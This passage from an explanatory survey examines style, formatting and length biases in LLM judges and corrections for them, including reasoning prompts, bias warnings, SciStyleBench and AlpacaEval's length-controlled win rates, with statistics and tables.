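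|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 69 | 23 | 11.5 points | below 0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Combined | 47 | 17 | 7.5 points | 0.0003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 62 | 33 | 7.3 points | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Swapping | 31 | 12 | 4.7 points | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Combined | 45 | 27 | 4.5 points | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Swapping | 26 | 14 | 3.0 points | 0.082 |
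| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Swapping | 19 | 16 | 0.8 points | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o | Combined | 42 | 39 | 0.8 points | 0.824 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores pairs that both methods got right or both got wrong. With c verdicts fixed and b spoiled, the test statistic is

χ² = (|c − b| − 1)² / (c + b)

For Claude with the combined strategy, this is (46 − 1)² / 92 = 22.0. A value this large would be very unlikely if the correction were as likely to spoil a verdict as to fix it.

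The rubric alone had little effect. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose by 0.03 to 0.04 for Llama, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude, barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell slightly for GPT-4o. Reasoning made a clear difference only for Claude, whose kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

Other experiments are more favourable to reasoning, though they mostly measure consistency instead of agreement with people. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges contradicted themselves more often when they gave a verdict without an explanation, but on hard items some of the best judges did about the same or slightly better without one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised average consistency from 83–91% to 91–94% across most of the biases tested. Modern reasoning models already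 do much of this reasoning by default, so an instruction to reason first may add less to them than it did to Claude Sonnet 4.

### How many of the gains are reliable?

Soumik made 20 comparisons between a correction and the ordinary method, so we would expect one to fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if no correction worked. To allow for this, Soumik used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

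The paper gives three different accounts of the result. Its abstract lists three gains that survive: the two largest from the combined strategy, and Claude's from reasoning. A table in the appendix marks only the two from the combined strategy. A paragraph in the same appendix refers to seven tests and lists Claude's two gains but not Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

The abstract and the table probably use different p-values. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004 for Claude's gain from reasoning, which is above the third threshold of 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. A regression that accounts for the repeated use of the same 400 pairs gives 0.0009, which is below it. The p-values for the combined strategy's gains with Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash fall below their thresholds under both methods. The paragraph about seven tests appears to be left over from the first version, because it gives a p-value of 0.012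 for swapping with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the revised table gives 0.735.

The change from 0.012 to 0.735 is a reason for caution. Swapping appeared to raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by about 4.5 points in the paper's first version, but by less than a point in the revised one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with the combined strategy instead rose from 0.463 to 0.549 in the revision, which made it the best judge in the study. Soumik used model names that can point to different versions over time, so exact replication may not be possible.

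With the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 at a much lower cost. Gemini reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per evaluation, and Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015. Soumik's headline claim is stronger: a mid-tier model with the right correction can outperform frontier judges. But the difference in agreement is only six verdicts out of 400, and each figure has a margin of error of about five points. Llama also reached 69.5%, and Soumik used it for free under the hosting service's terms at the time.

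### Agreement can rise while a bias remains

A correction that raises agreement with people doesn't necessarily reduce the preference for markdown. Position swapping, for instance, doesn't remove a stable preference for markdown or the effect of an apology.

Part of the gain in agreement may instead come from ties. People declared a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on only 17 under the ordinary method. It therefore disagreed with them on at least 80 pairs, so its agreement could not exceed 80%. Under the combined strategy, it declared 65 ties. If the strategy records a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts, it can match more of the human ties without changing the judge's preferences.

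Claude's improvement has a different source. It already declared 98 ties under the ordinary method, almost as many as people did, but often on the wrong pairs. With step-by-step reasoning it declared only 14, and its agreement still rose.

Soumik's length scores show that a judge can agree with people more often and still become more biased. Under the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama both agreed with people more often, but Gemini's preference for the longer answer rose from +0.24 to +0.36 and Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56. Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points while its length score went from −0.12 to +0.14. The 16 faulty pairs make the absolute scores unreliable, but the same pairs were in the test before and after the correction.

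The human labels may explain this. Chen and colleagues found that surface features alone can predict about two thirds of the MT-Bench votes in which people chose a winner. A judge that agrees more often with those votes may therefore be learning the voters' taste in style. Anyone correcting a style bias has to measure it again afterwards.

For formatting, Soumik recommends the more direct approach of converting both answers to the same format before judging, especially when the questions are technical. The judge then cannot reward differences in formatting. Conversion also removes any real benefit of a clear layout, and if done carelessly it could damage tables or code. It suits comparisons of accuracy or reasoning better than comparisons of readability.

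### Warning the judge, or asking it to criticise itself

A developer can also tell the judge about the bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. In one, the judge reads a warning about a particular bias before it sees the answers. In the other, the judge gives its verdict as usual, examines whether the bias influenced it, and decides again.

The formatting test pairs a wrong answer in professional formatting with a correct answer in plain text. The authority test adds invented citations and academic jargon to the wrong answer. Each test has 500 pairs, and the table shows how often the judge picked the correct answer.

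| Judge | Test | No correction | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

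The warning helped a great deal against false authority but not against formatting, where each judge made two to four more mistakes than without it. Self-criticism helped in both tests. In the formatting test, Gemma got 22 more answers right with it, but Claude, which had little room to improve, got only four more.

With false citations, the judge often recognised in its self-criticism that a citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. Self-criticism corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 initial mistakes, while the warning corrected 62.

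These figures may overstate how well both methods work. The answer with the suspicious feature is always the wrong one, so a judge that just penalizes formatting or citations would score very well. The test doesn't show whether a warned judge would also reject a well-formatted correct answer. Zhao and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when strict instructions to ignore citations made GPT-5.5 declare ties between answers of clearly different quality.

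Both methods also require the developer to name the bias, which they may not know in advance. When Claude had to look for "any systematic bias" instead, its accuracy on the formatting test was 97.4%, slightly below the result with no correction. The general version still worked well for position and emotional tone.

### Repeated votes and mixed panels

Repeated sampling asks the same judge for several verdicts on one pair and takes the majority. It reduces random variation, but it cannot remove a stable preference. If a judge has an 88% chance of picking markdown on each attempt, the majority of five votes will favor markdown about 99% of the time.

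In practice, the repeated votes are also far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between the errors of repeated votes on LLMBar, a benchmark that tests how well judges recognise which answer follows an instruction. It was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By the formula that Kohli used for panels, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth

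5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95) ≈ 1.04

independent votes. The developer pays for five judgments and gets hardly more information than from one.

Panels of different models do better, but strong judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate frontier judges, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The best panels mixed frontier models with openly available ones.

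*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of judges on ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Two judges were enough to reduce the average bias, and panels of more than three added little further benefit. Varying the prompt and rating scale between judges helped further.

A panel chosen for opposing biases, like the Strong jury in the Cohere study, would be hard to assemble for markdown. None of Soumik's five judges preferred prose overall, and only GPT-4o preferred it on any topic. In a vote among all five, the two Gemini models and Claude could form a majority for markdown.

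## Polished wrong answers against plain correct ones

A judge that prefers markdown to prose with the same content may only reflect some readers' taste. It is harder to defend a judge that picks a wrong answer over a correct one because the wrong answer is longer, more confident or better written.

### Factual errors, short answers and bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind. (Zhou and colleagues later used the same main title for their study of false refusals.) Wu and Aji took 40 general questions from the test set for the chatbot Vicuna and had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each, in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One kind was correct and well written. Three contained factual errors, ranging from one minor error, such as an invented name, to about three major ones. The other two were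 factually correct but imitated English learners who make spelling or grammar mistakes. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

For a question about dealing with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The answer with bad grammar gave sound advice, such as "get with plenty sleep".

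The judges were GPT-4, Claude-1, 377 crowd workers and 20 people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If answer types A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a tie as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means an expected score of 64%.

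| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
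| Correct, but only 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Both LLM judges rated answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and answers with major errors above correct ones with bad grammar. The experts instead put the correct answers with bad grammar 216 points above those with major errors, but their ratings are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the types of answer.

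GPT-4 sometimes identified an error in its explanation and still chose the longer answer, so these ratings do not prove that it missed the errors. Its instructions also told it to consider the level of detail. Wu and Aji therefore asked it about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, GPT-4 rated short correct answers (1158) well above those with several minor errors (993), and correct answers with bad grammar (1018) above those with major errors (794). Combining different qualities in one verdict therefore caused much of the problem.

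But language also affected the accuracy ratings. GPT-4 rated well-written answers with one minor factual error (1120) as more accurate than answers with bad grammar and no factual errors (1018). The experts rated the two types almost equally, at 1090 and 1076.

### LLMBar

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether judges can pick which of two responses follows an instruction. Of its 419 pairs, 319 are designed to mislead, often by making the worse response superficially more appealing. To make many of these, the researchers paired a weaker model's response to the real instruction with a stronger model's response to a similar but different one, which tends to read better but does the wrong task. They kept the pairs that misled judges based on ChatGPT, then checked them by hand. Human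 experts agreed on 95% of a sample of the misleading pairs. GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Explicit rules, such as giving priority to whether the response carries out the instruction, raised this to 80.8%. When GPT-4 also had to reason before its verdict, accuracy was only 76.6%, because its reasoning often favoured the superficially better response. Since the researchers selected the pairs for difficulty, these results don't show how often judges make such mistakes in ordinary use.

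### Five criteria and one overall verdict

Most judge prompts list several criteria and leave the judge to weigh them. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried to measure those weights in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. They modified the judge's instructions to define correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to ask for a verdict on each before the overall verdict. The instructions did not rank the criteria by importance. They defined good style as varied, creative and friendly writing without formulaic lists.

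The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges gave style and completeness the most weight, but the correlations alone cannot establish this. In a factor analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts, style, completeness and correctness were all about equally related to one common factor, so their effects are hard to distinguish. GPT-4o may also have formed a general impression of each answer and marked its style to match. Most models also had nearly the same safety score, so safety could explain little of the difference between them, however much the judges valued it.

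The researchers also edited one model's answers and measured how much its score fell, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Repetitive vocabulary lowered it by 8%, extreme brevity by 63% and a sarcastic tone by 96%. A score of 40 would fall to about 35 with one fact changed in every answer, but to below 2 with sarcasm. In a related test, adding references to every answer lowered the score by nearly half, and the judge often called them unnecessary.

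Some of these edits change much more of the answer than others. In the published example, the factual edit reverses one piece of data-formatting advice in a long plan for a chatbot, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line and the concise version omits much of the explanation. The experiment shows that the judge was lenient towards a single false statement, but not that it would accept an answer that was wrong throughout.

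### Judge scores and independent tests

Feuer and colleagues then compared judge preferences with tests that have known answers. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of such tests. The abstract claims that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. That claim is too strong for these figures, because with only eight models, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

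A more striking example is the researchers' comparison of models on their own benchmark, SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The models in the table are differently trained versions of Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu data | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie data | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
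| Magpie data, then preference training | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Preference training more than doubled the Magpie model's judge score, while its knowledge score fell. The Tulu model did better than the final Magpie model on all three independent measures, although the difference in instruction following is within the margin of error. Yet the Tulu model's judge score was only about a tenth of the final Magpie model's.

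The judge therefore rewarded something that the three measures did not capture. Feuer and colleagues believe this was a verbose, didactic and bland style. But Arena-Hard-Auto also includes requests for practical help that tests with fixed answers may not cover, so the comparison does not show that style explains the whole gap.

### One research idea in fifteen versions

Automated research systems can produce far more ideas than scientists can test, so a judge's ranking may determine which ideas receive time and money. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciStyleBench to measure how much such rankings depend on writing style. It uses 600 ideas from papers at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 versions of each idea.

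| Group | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reference | Original text; paraphrase; plain version without rhetoric |
| Style only | Verbose; grand narrative; overconfident; emphasis on novelty; emphasis on applications |
| Changed substance | Hollow; logically flawed; enriched with information |
| Mixed | Hollow with grand claims of novelty; flawed and overconfident; enriched and verbose; grand narrative with emphasis on novelty and applications |

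The judge rates each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, in three stages. In the first, it sees only the idea. In the second, it also receives titles and abstracts from a fixed collection of papers in the same field. In the third, it receives the titles and abstracts of 50 papers that the researchers found by searching for that idea. All versions of an idea come with the same papers in the same order.

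SciStyleBench has three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) shows how much ratings change when only the style changes. With J as the judge's rating, Ji and colleagues define it as the average of

|(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

The rating of the plain version cancels out, which leaves the average of

|J(styled) − J(paraphrase)|

If an overconfident version gets 7 for novelty and the paraphrase gets 6, the difference is 1. A lower SBI is better, but random variation also raises it, because every difference counts as positive. The measure E, which Lukassen and colleagues used for emotional tone, avoids this by subtracting the changes due to chance. Ji and colleagues don't state the length of the rating scale, so it is hard to tell whether a given SBI is large.

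The other two measures test whether the judge recognises the better idea:

SRR = share of pairs where J(stronger idea) > J(weaker idea)

AWR = share of pairs where J(strong idea, plain style) > J(weak idea, persuasive style)

The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) compares enriched ideas with plain ones, and plain ideas with hollow or flawed ones. Equal ratings count as failures in both SRR and the Adversarial Win Rate (AWR).

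### Results without a correction

Across four general-purpose judges and all three stages, the average SBI was 0.566, SRR was 0.504 and AWR was 0.554. The judges therefore failed to rate the strong, plain idea higher in nearly half of the adversarial pairs. Average AWR was 0.90 for Qwen3.5-4B but only 0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B.

A low SBI can mean that a judge gives everything similar ratings. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained to review papers, had an SBI of only 0.078 in the second stage, but it never rated the stronger idea higher. Giving the general-purpose judges literature about the idea had a similar but milder effect. Their average SBI fell from 0.73 in the first stage to 0.32 in the third, but their SRR also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44.

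Changing the style of all 600 ideas also changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30 in the ranking.

Some of these changes may reflect real differences in content. Two annotators checked whether the rewrites had altered the ideas. In the published table of 240 pairs, 92.5% kept the same scientific substance and 89.7% the same perceived quality. For the version that combined three kinds of hype, only 82.5% kept the same perceived quality.

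### Telling the judge which style to discount

Ji and colleagues' correction, SciStyleExtractor, is a separate model that reads the idea before the judge rates it. It writes the judge a short note with the type of style, how far the text departs from neutral writing, and an instruction about what to discount. For a wordy idea, the instruction might be not to reward elaboration. The judge receives no further training.

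To train the extractor, the researchers compare two sets of ratings for the same idea. The "teacher" judge receives an ideal note, and the "student" judge receives the extractor's note. Training reduces the loss

L = KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student)

where each P is a probability distribution over the judge's possible outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions are identical, so the extractor learns to write notes that have the same effect as the ideal ones. The extractor is based on Qwen3.5-4B and learned from 2,000 training pairs, with Qwen3.5-27B as the teacher.

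The table gives each judge's average over the three stages, before and after the correction.

| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.90 |

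All four judges became better at recognising stronger ideas, but the small improvement in average SBI comes entirely from the two smaller judges. The other two, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2, became more sensitive to style, which the correction is meant to reduce.

The large gains in AWR call for the same caution as Yin and colleagues' results on false citations, because a judge could get a perfect AWR just by penalising persuasive writing. This seems to have happened with Qwen3.5-4B when a general language model wrote the notes instead of the trained extractor. Its AWR was 1.00, but its SBI doubled to 1.28 and its SRR fell to 0.50.

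The trained extractor also raised SRR, which is better evidence of an improvement. Simply asking the judges to consider the influence of style had little effect, with an average SBI of 0.581, SRR of 0.551 and AWR of 0.571.

### Is clear writing part of quality?

One objection is that a judge may reasonably reward helpful style. This objection is strong against the correlations that Feuer and colleagues report. It is also strong against Wu and Aji's overall ratings of short answers, because short answers may leave out useful information.

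It also applies to part of the SBI. Style affected the clarity ratings most, by 1.185 points on average, and a good judge should notice when a wordy or grandiose rewrite makes an idea less clear. If the published averages cover the same ratings, excluding clarity lowers the SBI from 0.566 to about 0.41. The next largest effect was on feasibility, at 0.702, which is harder to justify because a confident tone doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out.

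Polish is a weak sign that a language model's answer is correct. Careful authors tend to write well, but language models can also write fluently about things they get wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between how relevant a legal answer seemed and whether it was correct. This evidence is indirect, since relevance is not the same as polish.

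The objection fails when the criterion excludes style. In LLMBar, the only criterion is which response follows the instruction, and Wu and Aji's separate accuracy question covers only facts and logic. The objection also fails in principle for AWR, because persuasive language cannot fix a flawed method.

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) isolates the effect more directly. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has correct and incorrect responses in three styles: concise, detailed plain text and detailed markdown. Researchers can therefore compare a judge's accuracy when the styles match with its accuracy when the wrong response is more elaborate. *RM-Bench* found that even leading reward models, which score responses to help train other models, struggled to beat chance when the wrong response had the style they favored.

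A newer result is better but still shows the effect. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev chose the correct response in 85.4% of pairs with matching styles and 76.6% of pairs where the wrong response was more elaborate, a drop of 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 10.6). Both figures come from the same prompts, so harder questions cannot explain the drop.

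## Length-controlled win rates in AlpacaEval

Evaluators can also keep the judge's verdicts and correct the win rate afterwards. One widely used correction, for response length, is part of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2023 to test how well chatbots follow instructions.

### The benchmark and its weakness

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 fixed instructions, a judge model compares the tested model's response with a baseline model's, in random order. Since version 2.0 (January 2024), the judge and the baseline have both been the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the average of the 805 probabilities is the win rate. The baseline therefore has a win rate of 50% against itself.

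AlpacaEval's designers knew that judges favoured long responses but did not correct for this at first, because people favoured them too. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when one response was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the first version's judge picked the longer one 68% of the time and crowd workers picked it 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer response agreed with the majority of workers in 62.2% of cases, close to the 65.7% for a single worker.

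This became a problem when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, because developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that changing the prompt was enough. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The request for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 15.8% of an older GPT-4 model with no such request.

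### The regression

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They modelled the probability that the tested model m beats the baseline b on instruction x as

P = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

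- θ_m and θ_b are the general strengths of the two models.
- d is the length of the tested model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.
- φ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models.
- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline.
- ψ_m and ψ_b describe how much each model's results depend on that difficulty.

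The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, so the effect levels off as the difference in length grows. A few hundred extra characters can still matter a lot.

The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction with one regression across all models on the leaderboard, in which they fix ψ_m − ψ_b at 1. They then hold these difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, choosing the values that best reproduce the judge's probabilities. A penalty on large coefficients reduces overfitting. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change existing scores.

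Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

As an example with invented numbers, let θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, φ = 1, ψ_m − ψ_b = 0.5 and s = 800 characters. On the first of three instructions, γ is 0.6 and the tested model's response is 800 characters longer. The sum is −0.4 + tanh(1) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66, which gives a win probability of 66.0%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.1 and the probability is 47.5%.

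| Instruction | γ | Extra characters | Length term | Win probability | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 800 | 0.76 | 66.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 400 | 0.46 | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1,600 | 0.96 | 66.0% | 42.6% |
| Average | | | | 57.9% | 40.4% |

The model seems to beat the baseline, but its length-controlled win rate is only 40.4%.

### Tests of the correction in 2024

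Dubois and colleagues repeated the verbosity test with the corrected score. The table shows how many points each model's win rate changed between the concise and the detailed prompt.

| Model | Raw win rate | Difference | Length-controlled win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
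| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.3 |

The length correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. It did much less for the other models, and the difference grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. The researchers' summary measure is more favourable: the normalised standard deviation across the concise, standard and detailed prompts fell from 25% to 10%. The project's documentation reports a drop from about 21% to 6%.

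The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while a Mistral-based model from Snorkel, which averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight. In general, commercial models gained, and open models trained on preference data lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

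The researchers compared the new ranking with Chatbot Arena's to see whether it was closer to human opinion. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive rather than strong (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also reward surface features, as the researchers acknowledge, so a high correlation does not show that the corrected score is free of such effects.

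The third test was an attempt to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts a model's responses to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about equally long. The model then loses whenever its response is short and wins whenever the lengths match, so a simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts many wins at equal length. When the researchers shortened GPT-4's responses this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

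They therefore added a weak penalty on φ, so the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only then to length. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%. That is still more than three times the raw figure, but GPT-4's complete responses scored at least 30%, so the developer would have gained nothing by cutting them short.

Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rate for responses longer than the baseline's and the win rate for shorter ones. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

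| Measure | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

(The raw sensitivity is 26% in this comparison and 25% in the paper's text.) Length normalisation did nearly as well as the regression and was more robust to truncation, but the researchers preferred the regression because its result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and if one model beats another 60% of the time, the other wins 40%.

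### When the longer response is better

If a model writes more mainly when it has more useful things to say, the length term absorbs some of that quality, and setting the term to zero removes that quality along with the effect of length itself. The method also uses a single φ for all 805 instructions, although detail may improve a travel plan and be unwelcome in the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a model's responses are nearly always much shorter than the baseline's, the data contain few comparisons at equal length, so the prediction relies heavily on the formula.

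Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges reward long responses mostly for the extra information in them. When they pasted GPT-4 Turbo's response three times in a row, its win rate fell below 50%. This fits the Cohere study, where the same GPT-4 Turbo preview disfavored padded copies, though it was judging safety there.

Hu and colleagues then compared length-controlled win rates with human choices. They had GPT-4 Turbo write concise responses, detailed ones, and "enhanced" ones, which the prompt said should be relevant and logical as well as detailed. In a second comparison, they replaced AlpacaEval's fixed baseline response with one from the same 200-word length range as the response being tested.

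| Responses | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, usual baseline | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

With the usual baseline, raw win rates were within about 5 points of human win rates, while length-controlled win rates differed from them by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw responses of different lengths, and the correction is meant to remove the effect of length.

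The last column is a better standard. Compared with it, the length-controlled win rates were close for detailed responses and too high for concise ones. The most serious error was for the enhanced responses, which people preferred to baseline responses of similar length 58.9% of the time. Their length-controlled win rate of 49.4% shows no improvement, so the correction seems to have removed a real gain in quality. The size of this error is uncertain, because GPT-4 had to write the new baseline responses to a set length, which may have made them worse and the enhanced responses look better.

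Whether to correct for length therefore depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a chatbot may want to know which responses people prefer as they are, including their useful detail, while someone testing a new training method may want to know whether it did more than make the model wordier. Hu and colleagues compared the open model Tülu 2 70B before and after preference training, which lengthened its responses from 184 words to 267. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 points against baselines of similar length, so most of the gain did not depend on its longer responses.

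### Use in 2025 and 2026

The original leaderboard is now mostly of historical interest. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software company's glossary entry, gives December 27, 2024 as the date of its last official update. The default judge is no longer available, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives March 26, 2026 as its shutdown date. A later notice on the same page lists the model again for October 2026, but a user's post under *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, confirms that it was already gone.

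New models therefore need a different judge, which makes their scores hard to compare with earlier scores. Dubois and colleagues had already tried three judges on five models. The ranking was the same with every judge, but Mistral Large's win rate varied from 28.2% to 45.5%.

Researchers still use the method. *SP^2DPO* (2026), on preference training, follows the official AlpacaEval 2.0 procedure, and *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same regression to a separate test of personalised responses. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the length correction built into Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark, to check that a training method did more than change the length of responses. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) found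 that raw and length-controlled win rates differed by only 1 to 2 points, which is unsurprising because the source text largely determines how long a good translation should be.

For open-ended questions, the length correction can still change which model ranks higher. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran AlpacaEval's instructions with three newer judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). All three gave Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5, whose responses were about 43% shorter on average (1,471 characters, compared with 2,577). Ayyagari then tried a logistic adjustment for length and, separately, a comparison limited to responses within 25% of the baseline's length. After correction, the order of the two models depended on the judge and the method. For example, Gemini and Sonnet both favoured Opus when only responses of similar length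 were compared.

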